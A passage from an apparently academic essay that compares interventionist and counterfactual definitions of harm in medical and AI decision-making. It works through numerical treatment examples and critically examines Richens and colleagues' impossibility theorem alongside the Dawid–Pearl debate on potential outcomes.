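E[μ(Y_1, 1) | L = l] < E[μ(Y_0, 0) | L = l]

Here μ is a utility that depends on the outcome and the treatment she received. L stands for her relevant features. These are measured before treatment, and doctors know whether the treatment does more good than harm on average among patients who share them. Each side of the inequality describes what happens under one action, so a randomized trial can estimate both. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) extends the definition to several treatments by comparing each with the existing standard of care.

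Sarvet and Stensrud say they promote neither this definition nor the counterfactual one, but they argue that theirs may be closer to medical ethics in practice. They cite Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which extends the duty not to harm to cover imposing risks of harm. When the outcome is uncertain, a doctor breaches this duty by departing from the standard of due care. If a trial finds a new drug to be as good as the old one, a doctor who prescribes it meets that standard, even though some patients may die on it who would have lived on the old one. If meeting the standard amounts to doing no harm, then "do no harm" can't mean "do no counterfactual harm".

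A defender of the counterfactual account of harm can reply that a standard of care settles whether the doctor is to blame, and that a blameless doctor may still have made her patient worse off. Sarvet and Stensrud have shown that medicine tolerates some counterfactual harm, but doctors can tolerate some harm and still want less of it.

### Why harm aversion costs lives

Suppose half of patients survive a disease untreated, and a treatment saves 30 patients in every hundred but kills 15. Another 35 survive either way and 20 die either way, so the treatment raises survival from 50% to 65%. An agent with λ = 2 gives the treatment a score of 0.65 − 2 × 0.15, or 0.35. Leaving patients untreated scores 0.5, so the agent refuses the treatment. Refusing spares 15 patients in every hundred but lets 30 others die, so 15 more die than if the agent had treated everyone.

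Sarvet and Stensrud give a general reason for this, building on work by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues. An interventionist who cares only about survival minimizes deaths. Someone with a counterfactual utility minimizes deaths subject to limits on how many people fall into certain types. A limit can rule out the option with the fewest deaths but can't add one with fewer, so "in general, more people will die". The two approaches often agree, though. An agent with λ below 1 would accept this treatment, and between treatments 1 and 2, harm aversion only breaks a tie.

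The objection is stronger from the point of view of a single patient. Nobody knows whether the treatment would save her or kill her, but she knows that it raises her chance of survival from 50% to 65%. If survival is all she cares about, she will ask for the treatment, and so will the other ninety-nine, so an agent that refuses is protecting them from a risk that each of them would want to take.

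A defender of harm aversion will say that deaths don't all count equally. In the 2026 extended version of *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues use a well-known kind of case to show this. Billy, a healthy man, is walking past a hospital where five patients will die unless each gets a different organ. Killing Billy for his organs would save all five, but almost everybody thinks it would be monstrous. If the default is that all six continue in their present state of health, taking the organs harms Billy, and leaving him alone harms nobody.

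But the operation also counts as harming Billy under the interventionist definition, because we know who he is and it reduces his chance of survival from nearly 1 to 0. In Dawid and Senn's setting, each treatment affects only the person who gets it, so a doctor who maximizes recoveries never has to sacrifice a patient she could have identified beforehand. The 15 patients whom the treatment kills differ from Billy because nobody could have identified them beforehand. People disagree about whether that difference matters morally, and Billy's case doesn't resolve the disagreement.

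Sarvet and Stensrud also worry about a government adopting a harm-averse policy. Officials could count the deaths, but nobody could identify the 15 people the policy had spared, so the public could never check directly whether it had worked. Officials would not know that there were 15, because a trial of this treatment would show only survival rates of 50% and 65%, which are compatible with any P(H) from 0 to 0.35. With λ = 2, the treatment's score is 0.65 − 2P(H), so the agent should treat if P(H) is below 0.075 and refuse if it is above.

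The analyst therefore needs a way to decide without knowing P(H). One method is to minimize the worst possible regret. Refusing loses 0.15 if P(H) is 0, but treating loses 0.55 if it is 0.35, so an analyst using this method would refuse. Another analyst might argue from biology that P(H) is probably about 0.05, which gives a score of 0.55, and decide to treat. The two analysts reach different decisions with the same data and the same λ. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that an interventionist doesn't face this extra choice.

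### Caution without counterfactuals

An interventionist need not maximize survival. μ can depend on the action itself and on anything that happens under it, which leaves a good deal of room for caution.

The simplest method is to assign a lower utility to the outcomes we especially want to avoid. Shahn and Stensrud (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?*, allow a patient's outcome to be a weighted average of several results, including side effects. Sawant and Stensrud use an invented example of latent tuberculosis to show how much the weights matter. Without treatment, one patient in six dies within a year and the rest stay as they are. Strong antibiotics cure half the patients, with side effects, and leave the other half with extensively drug-resistant disease. Weak antibiotics fully cure one in six and leave the rest with a less resistant form.

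| Outcome | Utilities that favour treating | Utilities that favour waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0 | 0 |
| Extensively drug-resistant disease | 3 | 1 |
| Multidrug-resistant disease | 4 | 5 |
| Latent disease | 5 | 8 |
| Cured, with side effects | 9 | 9 |
| Cured, without side effects | 10 | 10 |
| *Average with no treatment* | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| *Average with strong antibiotics* | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| *Average with weak antibiotics* | 5.0 | 5.8 |

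A patient who thinks extensively drug-resistant disease is nearly as bad as death should go without antibiotics, and she can decide this from trial results alone.

We can score treatment 2 the same way, counting survival as 1, death from the disease as 0, and death from the allergy as −1. Treatment 1 still scores 0.8, while treatment 2 falls to 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. This needs no counterfactuals, only doctors who can recognize an allergic death. It also fits Richens and colleagues' initial moral argument that patients who die on treatment 2 die of the treatment and not of the disease.

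Richens and colleagues accept that an extra cost on deaths after treatment 2 could work in their example, but they object that no fixed cost will work everywhere. Suppose the disease becomes deadlier, so that only 10% of untreated patients survive. Treatment 1's survival rate falls to 64%, while treatment 2's stays at 80%. With a score of −1 for an allergic death, treatment 2 still scores 0.6, so the agent chooses treatment 1 and 16 more patients in every hundred die. Yet of the 20 in every hundred who would die of the allergy under treatment 2, only two would have survived the disease untreated. An agent with λ = 2 would have scored treatment 2 at 0.6 before the change, as the fixed cost does, but now scores it at 0.76 and chooses it.

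An interventionist has two answers. She can change the penalty when the disease changes, although she would need a reason to pick one number over another. Or she can keep the original penalty, because all 20 patients still die of a drug that a doctor gave them. In that case she disagrees with Richens and colleagues about what is bad about these deaths, and it isn't obvious that she is wrong.

Finding out who is allergic is better still. A trial that tested for the allergy would show that treatment 2 reduces allergic patients' survival from 50% to 0 and raises other patients' survival from 50% to 100%. This reduction is interventionist harm, and everyone can agree to stop giving allergic patients the drug. If the hospital gives treatment 2 to the 80 patients without the allergy and treatment 1 to the 20 with it, 96 of the hundred survive.

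On this view, P(H) is useful even if we aren't harm-averse. Shahn and Stensrud imagine an ideal doctor who treats everybody whom the treatment would help and nobody whom it would hurt. Compared with treating everyone, she saves the patients whom the treatment would have killed, so P(H) is the most that any doctor's judgement could add to the survival rate. Her judgement would raise the number of survivors in a hundred from 80 to 90 with treatment 2 alone, and from 65 to 80 with the treatment that saves 30 and kills 15. A high P(H) is then a reason to look for a test that identifies the patients who would be harmed, but not a reason to withhold the treatment in the meantime.

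Some doctors may believe they can already spot the patients at risk. Shahn and Stensrud show how to check this belief against data on ordinary care. Suppose treating everyone raises the average outcome by 0.25 over treating no one, while ordinary care raises it by only 0.05. If every doctor does at least as well as treating no one, and doctors with different habits see similar patients, then at most 20% (0.05/0.25) of consultations are with a doctor who does as well as treating everyone.

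The useful feature can also be non-biological, such as what a patient would have chosen. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, a 2024 reply to Mueller and Pearl by Sarvet and Stensrud, uses this feature. In the invented data, treatment causes 70 more deaths per hundred among the men who would have refused it. Sarvet and Stensrud argue from this that an interventionist will find harm in the same data where a counterfactual analyst does.

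Relying on subgroups is difficult because somebody has to find them. Until a laboratory invents the allergy test, treatment 2 does no interventionist harm compared with no treatment. Once the test exists, the drug counts as harming every allergic patient who takes it, although its effect on her body hasn't changed. It is odd for harm to depend on whether a test exists, but much less odd if we want to know what a doctor should have done, because that depends on what she could find out.

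A hospital could also restrict the kinds of action it permits, for example by banning any drug whose own toxic effects kill more than 1% of patients. This would allow treatment 1 but ban treatment 2. If the hospital had only treatment 2, the ban would reduce the number of survivors from 80 to 50. Such a restriction, or an extra penalty on allergic deaths, can lead to more deaths, just as harm aversion can. The advantage for the interventionist is that anyone can check whether the hospital followed its rule and measure how much the rule raised the number of deaths.

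Richens and colleagues reply, as they do for Alice's $10 trade, that whoever writes the rules has to know the options in advance, and that an assistant is useful partly because it finds options nobody has thought of.

For an agent with many options its designer didn't foresee, the designer might use a more general penalty, on any departure from the distribution of outcomes expected if the agent did nothing. Suppose we measure the departure by the share of patients who would have to change category to turn one distribution into the other. If we record only survival and death, both treatments score 0.3, because each raises the number of survivors by 30 in a hundred. The penalty can't distinguish the treatments, and it discourages the agent from curing people. Penalizing only changes for the worse would no longer discourage cures, but neither treatment would get any penalty.

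The penalty works better if we record the cause of death. Treatment 1 still scores 0.3. Treatment 2 scores 0.5, because 30 survivors and 20 allergic deaths replace all 50 deaths from the disease. But a defender of counterfactual harm can return to the drug that saves half of its patients and kills the other half. If the deaths all look alike, the distribution is the same as if the agent had done nothing, so any penalty of this kind is zero.

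### The reply in *Quantifying Harm*

In their extended paper, Beckers and colleagues answer Dawid and Senn. They attribute to Mueller and Pearl the rule of treating if P(B) is greater than (1 + λ)P(H), which becomes Dawid and Senn's own rule when λ is 0. So Dawid and Senn are attacking a more general version of their own rule. Likewise, Sarvet and Stensrud's interventionist, who maximizes expected utility, uses Richens and colleagues' rule with λ set to 0.

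The reply shows that Dawid and Senn's rule contains a moral judgement, but not that λ should be higher. A doctor who follows the rule accepts one patient killed for each patient saved, and she can't defend that ratio just by calling it standard statistics. Dawid and Senn could still say that 0 is special, since it is the only value for which the decision never depends on the coupling, and no other value leads to more recoveries.

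Beckers and colleagues also think that their wider criticisms of maximizing expected utility apply to Dawid and Senn and to Sarvet and Stensrud. In one example, a driverless car that travels at 80% of the speed limit halves a one-in-a-million risk of death per trip. If death is bad enough, maximizing expected utility favours the slower car, but most people want the faster one even when they know the numbers. Another criticism concerns fairness. Two policies might each harm 1,000 people out of 100,000, but we would feel very differently about them if one policy's victims all came from the same poor community.

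These are fair criticisms of adding up expected utilities, but they don't show that harm aversion needs counterfactuals. Beckers and colleagues explain the preference for faster cars by supposing that people treat very small probabilities as zero, and an interventionist could adjust the probabilities of actual outcomes in the same way. Researchers running a trial or a public health agency can also report results separately for each community, which would reveal an unequal burden if a policy left one of them worse off on average.

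Beckers and colleagues don't side with Mueller and Pearl either, and fault both them and Richens and colleagues for measuring harm against no treatment. Dawid and Senn's rule doesn't have this problem. If a doctor withholds a treatment that would have raised survival from 50% to 65%, the rule counts that as a mistake, regardless of which option is considered the default.

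## What the impossibility theorem proves

An interventionist can build caution into her scores, for example by giving allergic deaths a lower utility. But Richens and colleagues claim that any score based only on actual outcomes will lead an agent to do needless harm in some environment. Their proof is short, and the two treatments that each raise survival from 50% to 80% can illustrate it.

### The definitions and the theorems

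In the theorem, a factual objective is the average value of some function J(a, x, y) of the action a, the context x and the outcome y that occurred. It is expected utility when J is the utility function U. J can also be a cost function or a reinforcement learning reward, and it can include ratings from patients and doctors. Anyone with records of actions, contexts and outcomes can estimate this average without a causal model.

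Richens and colleagues then set a low bar for J to clear. They don't require the agent to have any particular harm aversion λ, only to avoid harm that brings no gain. An action a is strictly harmful in context x and environment M if some other action a′ satisfies both

E[U | a′, x] ≥ E[U | a, x]

E[h | a′, x; M] < E[h | a, x; M]

where M is the structural causal model of the environment. In words, some alternative is at least as good for the person on average and does less counterfactual harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful, because treatment 1 has the same survival rate and harms nobody, while treatment 2 harms ten patients in a hundred.

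An objective is strictly harmful in an environment if at least one policy that maximizes it there sometimes takes a strictly harmful action. For example, an agent that counts survivors is indifferent between the two treatments. It might choose treatment 1 every time, but its objective is still strictly harmful because choosing treatment 2 would also maximize it, and that choice is sometimes strictly harmful.

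The theorems also require the patient's utility to be outcome dependent for the set of actions. This means that, for any two actions in the set, the best outcome under either one is better than the worst outcome under the other. A patient who would rather die treated than live untreated fails this condition, and she can choose treatment without any statistics.

A shift in the outcome distribution is any change in the background variable behind the outcome, or in the equation that turns this variable into an outcome. Despite the name, such a shift can leave the distribution of outcomes under every action unchanged, and the proof depends on shifts that do.

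After the decomposition of expected utility into benefit and harm, which is their Theorem 1, Richens and colleagues prove three results:

- **Theorem 2.** Harm-penalized utility is not strictly harmful in any environment, for any λ above 0.
- **Theorem 3.** If the user's utility is outcome dependent for the default action and one other action, some shift makes expected utility a strictly harmful objective.
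- **Theorem 4.** If it is outcome dependent for the default and two other actions, then for every factual objective there is a shift that makes the objective strictly harmful.

Theorem 2 takes one line to prove. If a′ has at least as much expected utility as a and does less harm, it scores higher on utility minus λ times harm, so the agent doesn't choose a. (The printed proof has a plus sign where the minus should be, but the argument is sound.)

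For Theorem 3, Richens and colleagues construct an environment in which an action and the default have the same expected utility, but the action harms some people. The earlier drug that leaves survival at 50% is an example if each patient's outcome with the drug is independent of their outcome without it. The drug then kills a quarter of the patients, but an agent that maximizes survival is indifferent between prescribing it and not, so it may prescribe it.

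The exact tie is essential. If the drug raised survival to 50.1%, leaving patients untreated would no longer be as good on average, so prescribing the drug would not be strictly harmful, though it would still kill almost a quarter of patients. An agent with λ above about 0.004 would refuse to prescribe it. Expected utility therefore fails the test only when two options tie, and it passes in cases where a harm-averse person would object strongly.

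### Changing who is harmed without changing the results

The proof of Theorem 4 starts with a model in which every patient's potential outcomes are independent of one another. For each patient, the model draws an outcome for each action separately, using that action's outcome distribution, and the doctor's choice determines which outcome occurs. In structural causal model terms, the background variable is the full set of draws, and the equation for Y selects the one that matches the action. Such a model can reproduce any outcome distributions.

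With 50% survival untreated and 80% under a treatment, independence means that the treatment kills 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, of patients who would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues then change the coupling. They add an amount φ to the two groups of patients for whom the treatment makes no difference and subtract φ from the other two groups:

| Type of patient | Share | φ = 0.1 | φ = 0 | φ = −0.1 |
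|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives either way | 0.4 + φ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Killed by the treatment | 0.1 − φ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Saved by the treatment | 0.4 − φ | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Dies either way | 0.1 + φ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

Both survival rates stay the same, at 0.8 and 0.5, because φ cancels out. Since no share can be negative, φ can range from −0.1 to 0.1, and the harm from 0.2 down to 0. (The appendix has the sign the wrong way round and treats a positive φ as raising the harm. This only swaps the names of two environments.)

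In the original example, treatment 1 has the coupling in the φ = 0.1 column and treatment 2 has the one in the φ = 0 column. But we can change φ separately for each treatment.

Suppose a designer gives deaths after treatment 2 an extra penalty, and the agent therefore chooses treatment 1. We set φ to −0.1 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2, so that treatment 1 harms twenty patients in a hundred and treatment 2 harms nobody. The outcome distributions don't change, so both treatments keep the same scores and the agent still chooses treatment 1. If the objective had scored treatment 2 higher, it would already have been strictly harmful in the original example. If it had scored them equally, some policy that maximizes it would choose the more harmful treatment.

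Recording the cause of death doesn't solve this problem. If treatment 2 causes twenty allergic deaths in a hundred patients, the disease might have killed all twenty anyway, or none of them. Treatment 1 could likewise have worsened the disease in some of the patients who died of it.

The penalty on treatment 2 can also make the agent choose the worse treatment when survival rates differ. Suppose the designer scores survival as 1, death after treatment 2 as −1, and any other death as 0. The designer is in effect guessing that treatment 2 is the one that does the harm. If treatment 1 saves 80 patients in a hundred, it scores 0.8. If a share s of patients survive on treatment 2, it scores s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1, which is below 0.8 until s reaches 0.9. So the agent chooses treatment 1 even if treatment 2 saves 85 patients in a hundred and harms none, while treatment 1 harms twenty.

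The argument applies to any objective that takes the same value whenever the outcome distributions are the same, not only to averages of a function J. One example is a penalty on variance, which isn't the average of any fixed function of the outcome. Another is what Koch and colleagues call an additive counterfactual utility, which adds up separate scores for each potential outcome, including those of actions not taken. Such a utility might give one point if a patient lives and subtract half a point if she would have lived untreated. A trial can identify its average, because the average depends only on the separate outcome distributions. Counterfactual harm is not additive, since it counts only patients who die on the treatment *and* would have lived without it.

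### Where the theorem needs exceptions

Theorem 4 is false as stated. It is stated for any factual objective, but it fails for one that gives one point for taking the default action and nothing for anything else. An agent with this objective always takes the default. Richens and colleagues prove in a separate lemma that the default does zero harm in every model, and no alternative can do less harm than zero, so the agent never takes a strictly harmful action in any environment.

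The gap in the proof is that it never lets the agent simply take the default. If the two non-default actions are equally harmful, the proof compares them only with each other. If one is more harmful, the agent chooses between the less harmful one and a random mixture of the default and the more harmful one.

We can repair the theorem for our example. Suppose a factual objective strictly prefers one of the treatments to doing nothing in at least one environment. We set the untreated survival rate close to the rate at which doing nothing scores lowest, and set the survival rate under both treatments close to the rate that gives the highest score either treatment can get. At least one treatment then scores higher than doing nothing. The agent chooses the higher-scoring treatment, and we can adjust the couplings so that this treatment is the more harmful of the two. A factual objective can therefore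 avoid this result only if it never strictly prefers a treatment to doing nothing.

A designer has little use for such an objective, but the exception supports Beckers and colleagues' complaint that when harm is measured against no treatment, an agent can avoid it by helping nobody.

A more useful exception arises when the default has a certain result. Suppose Alice's money is in an insured account and will be worth $100 if her assistant does nothing. The harm of any investment is then the amount by which it falls short of $100, and we can calculate this from the return that actually occurred. An assistant that maximizes

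U − λ max{0, 100 − U}

has a factual objective, but this objective is also exactly harm-penalized utility, so by Theorem 2 it is never strictly harmful. The definition of outcome dependence allows this case as long as the investments can end up either above or below $100. The proof, however, assumes that the default has a best outcome that is better than its worst. Theorem 4 therefore also needs the condition that the utility of the default depends on what happens.

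### Two agents with the same records

The agents in Theorems 2 and 4 have different information as well as different objectives, which matters because the theorems together seem to show that an agent with harm-penalized utility is safe and one with a factual objective is not. Richens and colleagues say that they assume knowledge of the structural causal model, and the agent in Theorem 2 calculates harm from the true model, while the agent in Theorem 4 has only outcome statistics.

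Suppose instead that both agents have only the records of treated and untreated patients. In one possible world, treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms twenty in a hundred, and in another the reverse is true. With harm-penalized utility, the harmless treatment should score 0.8 and the harmful one 0.8 − 0.2λ. But the records are the same in both worlds, so the harm-averse agent cannot tell which treatment should get which score. If it considers the two worlds equally likely, it expects a harm of 0.1 from each treatment and is indifferent between them, like the agent that counts survivors. If it always chooses the same treatment, it takes a strictly harmful action in one of the worlds.

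Richens and colleagues emphasize that factual agents fail even if they are allowed to retrain after the shift, but retraining doesn't help harm-averse agents either. The new records look just like the old ones, so a harm-averse agent that had the right model before the shift will keep using it after it has become wrong. The theorem establishes that an agent needs information about the coupling to avoid strict harm reliably while still treating people, but giving it a counterfactual objective doesn't supply that information.

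An outside observer has a similar problem. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an AI system whose internal model correctly predicts the effect of each of its decisions in the environment where people have watched it. They prove that these observers can use its behaviour to put bounds on how much harm its model attributes to those decisions, but cannot determine the exact amount.

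### When nobody knows the model

Richens and colleagues discuss this limitation in an appendix, where they accept that calculating harm by counterfactual inference is not always appropriate when nobody has the true model or a good approximation to it. They suggest, among other options, using the largest harm compatible with the data. If an action's benefit is at least 1 + λ times its harm under this worst-case assumption, the ratio is also at least 1 + λ for the true harm.

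For each of our two treatments, the largest possible harm is 0.2, so both score 0.8 − 0.2λ. The agent can't tell them apart and may choose the strictly harmful one. This is unavoidable because the bound is calculated from outcome distributions, so the argument of Theorem 4 applies to it. If λ is above 1.5, both scores are below 0.5, so the agent leaves everyone untreated, even in the original example where treatment 1 harms nobody. The bound does guarantee the ratio of benefit to harm, but keeping that guarantee may mean thirty more deaths per hundred patients.

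Richens and colleagues also suggest approximating the model. They cite neural networks that generate the brain scan a patient with multiple sclerosis would have had without the disease, and a reinforcement learning agent for treating depression whose developers learned a causal model of how patients respond. They also point out that people reason about what would have happened without having perfect models of the world. That is true, but if a network learns from one outcome per patient, the coupling it uses has to come from its design or its developers' assumptions. Richens and colleagues expect harm-averse agents to be vulnerable to misspecified models.

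One of Richens and colleagues' own examples shows how much can depend on this. They add a term η(10 − 0.5a) to a patient's improvement at dose a in their aripiprazole model, where η is a standard normal variable. Untreated patients then vary a lot, and the variation shrinks as the dose rises. The dose with the best average improvement is 19.3 mg a day. Richens and colleagues compare it with the dose chosen by a risk-averse agent, which subtracts β times the variance from the average improvement. They claim that for every β above 0, the risk-averse dose gives less benefit and does more harm.

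The claim about benefit is correct, but the equation as written gives the opposite result for harm. With β at about 0.21, the risk-averse agent chooses 17.3 mg. If we subtract a patient's untreated outcome from her treated one, the new term leaves −0.5aη, which varies more at higher doses. The expected harm is about 0.87 points on the symptom scale at 19.3 mg and 0.63 at 17.3 mg, so the risk-averse dose is less harmful. The claim about harm would hold if a single background variable drove all the variation that depends on the dose. The expected harm would then be about 0.10 at 19.3 mg and 0.14 at 17.3 mg. Both versions give the same distribution of outcomes at every dose, so we could not learn from a trial which dose is less harmful.

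### Does the theorem assume what its critics deny?

Richens and colleagues say that the policies in Theorem 3 are harmful "with respect to Definition 2", which is the counterfactual comparative account. The theorem would be false if it used interventionist harm instead, because an agent that maximizes the patient's expected utility never does interventionist harm when the comparison action is available. Changing the coupling also doesn't affect anything an interventionist measures.

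So the theorem can't persuade someone who rejects the counterfactual definition, and she can even use it to argue for her own side. She may say that if two worlds agree on every result that a trial of the treatments could produce, a concept of harm that requires the doctor to act differently in them is a poor guide to treating patients. Sarvet and Stensrud don't go that far. They think that practical and philosophical considerations challenge the core premises of the counterfactual approach, but they also call the choice of a utility function and a framework for decisions "highly subjective". In their reply to Mueller and Pearl, they argue that both kinds of analysis lead to equivalent decisions in "uncontroversial settings". That is compatible with Theorem 4, because the two sides dispute whether a difference in coupling alone should change a decision.

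The theorem matters more to people who accept the counterfactual definition but hope to avoid the untestable part, for example by using human feedback to teach an agent to avoid harm without an explicit causal model. Richens and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that manages Alice's health and learns from ratings from Alice and her doctors, who penalize actions that look harmful compared with standard treatment. The assistant appears safe, so its makers deploy it widely. But if the coupling changes and the doctors see the same recoveries and deaths as before, they have no reason to change their ratings. If they could see some sign of the change, it would be part of the recorded outcome, and we could construct another shift that leaves this sign unchanged too.

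### Harm that nobody can see

The proof shows that counterfactual harm is not, in general, a function of the outcome distributions, but this doesn't imply that agents trained on outcomes will do damage that anyone could notice. In the shift that turns treatment 1 from harmless to harmful, eighty patients in a hundred survive both before and after, so no hospital's death rate would rise.

The theorem also doesn't show that such a shift is likely. Richens and colleagues write that agents with factual objectives are "guaranteed to pursue harmful policies" after certain shifts, but they prove only that such shifts exist. For treatment 1 to change in this way, it would have to start killing twenty in every hundred patients who would otherwise live, and at the same moment start saving exactly another twenty who would otherwise die. It is far-fetched that this would happen in a hospital. The theorem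 is easier to take seriously as a statement about ignorance, since we may have been in either world all along and can't tell which from the survival rates.

Other kinds of shift do cause visible damage. In an example from Bellot and colleagues, 40% of patients recover under the first of two treatments and 60% under the second. Two models agree on how often each combination of blood pressure and recovery occurs under each treatment. Then patients start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at the better level. The recovery rates for the two treatments become 20% and 80% in the first model, but 80% and 40% in the second. If the first model is true and the agent relies on the second, it will switch to the first treatment, and only 20% of patients will recover when 80% could have. Doctors would notice this, and an agent that learned from the new results could correct its mistake.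 The mistake comes from a wrong model of how the treatment works, which is as much a problem for a harm-averse agent as for one that counts recoveries.

### What knowledge of mechanisms can add

The best reply for Richens and colleagues is that people usually know more than outcome distributions. They describe treatment 1 as either curing a patient or having no effect. A doctor might learn this from laboratory work on how the drug acts, and she would then know that the drug kills nobody. Trials alone would not establish that, just as records of trades would not show that Alice's $10 is extra.

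One assumption of this kind can be enough. Data generally don't identify the average of a loss that depends on several potential outcomes, even when treatment is as good as randomly assigned, but *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) gives conditions under which they do. If there are only two possible outcomes and the treatment can affect people in only one direction, every such loss becomes additive, and the data identify its average. If treatment 1 never makes anyone worse off, it kills no one, which leaves only the φ = 0.1 column of the table.

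If researchers discover that a treatment works differently in a new population, a harm-averse agent can update its estimate of harm and keep the same λ. The designer of a factual agent would have to work out a new penalty by hand. Theorem 4 shows that no penalty chosen in advance will suit every case, unless the agent never prefers a treatment to doing nothing or the default's outcome is certain. Richens and colleagues want agents to retrain in new environments without anyone adjusting their objectives, and a counterfactual objective can allow this when somebody knows the mechanism.

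They also mention simulations, where the programmer knows the state of every background variable. An agent could try one action, then rerun the simulation with the same random numbers and a different action, and so directly measure how much harm the first action does in the simulation. Applying that measurement to real patients requires the further assumption that their outcomes under different actions are coupled in the same way.

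Beliefs about mechanisms can also be wrong, and the outcomes of treatment may never reveal the error. A doctor who wrongly believes that treatment 1 harms nobody expects eighty of every hundred patients to survive on it. Eighty will also survive if the treatment kills the other twenty, who would have lived without it, so even a million patients would give her no new reason to doubt her belief.

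## Whether the unchosen outcome is a fact at all

Even data from a million patients could not show a doctor whether treatment 1 kills anyone, so we might wonder whether there is a fact for her to discover. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, Dawid (2000) argued that statisticians can study the effects of treatments without supposing that each patient also has an outcome for the treatment she didn't get. In *Comment*, a reply published with Dawid's paper, Pearl (2000) defended the use of such outcomes as ordinary science. If there are no facts about such outcomes, there may be no counterfactual harm for an agent to avoid.

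### Dawid's argument

Dawid notes that no trial can reveal how a patient's potential outcomes are coupled. He then applies what he calls Jeffreys's law: if no observation can distinguish two models, they should lead to the same conclusions. The inert and split models from section 1 fit the same trial results but give P(H) values of 0 and 0.5. By this principle we should draw no conclusion that depends on P(H), because its value would come from an assumption that no data could test.

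A doctor can still decide by comparing her patient's chances with and without treatment. Both are predictions about a single outcome, Y, under different conditions, so she doesn't need a pair of outcomes (Y_0, Y_1).

Dawid also objects to the pair of outcomes itself. On the usual definition, both outcomes are fixed before the doctor decides, and the decision only determines which one is seen. Dawid calls this fatalism. The patient's response might instead depend on chance events after the treatment begins. Dawid and Senn say that the pair makes sense only if the present state of the universe and the laws of physics determine everything that will happen. Even then, they find it hard to reconcile the pair with a doctor who is free to choose. In the interview *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid said "I don't regard the future as determined", particularly where his own actions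 may affect it.

He doesn't reject every "what if" question. Before the doctor decides, "Would the patient survive if I gave her treatment 1?" is a hypothetical question about the future, which the doctor can test by giving the treatment. "Would she have survived without it?", asked afterwards, is counterfactual. P(H) is hard to classify as either hypothetical or counterfactual. The doctor needs it while both options are still open, but it is the probability of a combination of outcomes from two futures, at most one of which will happen.

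### Unobservable, unreal or irrelevant

People who call potential outcomes metaphysical may mean that nobody can observe both outcomes, that the pair doesn't exist, or that it doesn't matter. Each claim needs its own argument.

Everyone in this debate accepts that nobody can observe both outcomes of the same treatment decision, but this is a problem only for their joint distribution. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) agrees with Dawid that the joint distribution is metaphysical, but says he is wrong about the separate distributions of Y_1 and Y_0, because data can refute claims about those. Researchers can also keep using structural equations. The review *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) explains that these yield a joint distribution only if we assume that a person's random noise would be identical under different interventions. Without this assumption, which also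 produced the low harm figures for aripiprazole, the equations still predict what each intervention would do.

Saying that the pair of outcomes doesn't exist is a stronger claim than saying that nobody can observe it. If a laboratory loses a blood sample, nobody will ever learn the patient's sugar level, but she still had one. Dawid needs his additional premise, that the future is not determined, to argue that a patient's unchosen outcome is different from that sugar level.

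Whether the pair matters depends on what we want to know or achieve. A doctor who only wants as many recoveries as possible can ignore it, even if it exists, but it is harder to ignore when asking why a patient died. Dawid himself accepts that counterfactuals are relevant to the causes of past events, and he told his interviewer that he hadn't been able to escape them, "which annoys me".

Because nobody can observe the pair, a harm-averse doctor would have to guess at P(H), but that doesn't show that she shouldn't care about it. To show that, a critic has to argue either that there is no fact to guess at or that P(H) doesn't matter morally.

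### Pearl's reply

Pearl thinks "counterfactual" is a misnomer, because counterfactual statements have the same kind of empirical content as scientific laws. Suppose a resistor carries 1 ampere at 2 volts. Ohm's law implies that at 3 amperes the voltage would have been 6. Nobody can pass both currents through the resistor at the same moment, but we can test the law by changing the current and measuring again. The comparison works because the resistor behaves the same way each time. We can't repeat the test on a patient who has died, and the next patient may not be like her.

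Pearl answers the charge of fatalism by including in a patient's background variable everything that might affect her response, including biological, psychological and spiritual factors, both before and after the treatment. Once all of these have particular values, each option leads to one outcome, so the patient belongs to one of the four types. The probabilities describe our ignorance of the factors. On this view, her outcomes need not be settled when the doctor decides, because later events count too. But Pearl still assumes that all the factors together determine the outcome of each option. He points out that, outside quantum mechanics, no data have conflicted with this assumption. A model with enough hidden factors can fit any trial, though, so the absence of conflict is weak evidence for the assumption.

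Pearl also thinks that Dawid's warning about untestable assumptions is self-defeating. He argues that relying on an untestable assumption is harmless if the conclusion has no practical consequences, and that if it does have them, we can use them to test the assumption. This argument doesn't cover harm aversion. An agent that believes treatment 2 harms more patients than treatment 1 will choose treatment 1, which is a practical consequence. But eighty patients in a hundred will survive whether the belief is true or false, so nothing we could check afterwards would test it.

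Pearl has a better reply for treatments that people take repeatedly. One of Dawid's own examples is the question "My headache has gone. Is it because I took aspirin?" Pearl reads this as a prediction about the person's next headache. People whom aspirin has helped should be more likely than average to benefit from it again, and an experimenter can test this by following them over time.

Suppose that 80% of headaches clear up with aspirin and 50% without it, and that each person always responds in the same way. If aspirin never prevents a recovery, it helps 30% of people, while 50% recover either way. Among those who recovered after taking it, 30 out of 80 needed it, so 37.5% will still have a headache if they all go without aspirin next time. If the two outcomes are instead independent across people, the figure will be 50%. The experiment can therefore reveal the coupling between the outcomes,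 as long as people keep responding in the same way.

But if the factors behind each headache are new, half of these people will still have a headache without aspirin, whatever the coupling was during the first headache. Pearl acknowledges that his test requires stable characteristics and says experimenters can in principle check for them, but no version of the test would work for a drug that can kill.

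Pearl also complains that Dawid is a dogmatic empiricist, who wants every term in an analysis to refer to something testable. Pearl compares this to banning division so that nobody divides by zero. A pragmatic empiricist will use any theory that helps, including one about unobservable individual effects, provided that the final question is testable. This is a good defence of using potential outcomes as a step in calculating an average treatment effect. It is less helpful for P(H) in a trial of a possibly fatal drug, because there the answer itself is untestable.

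### The exchange over Dawid's foundations

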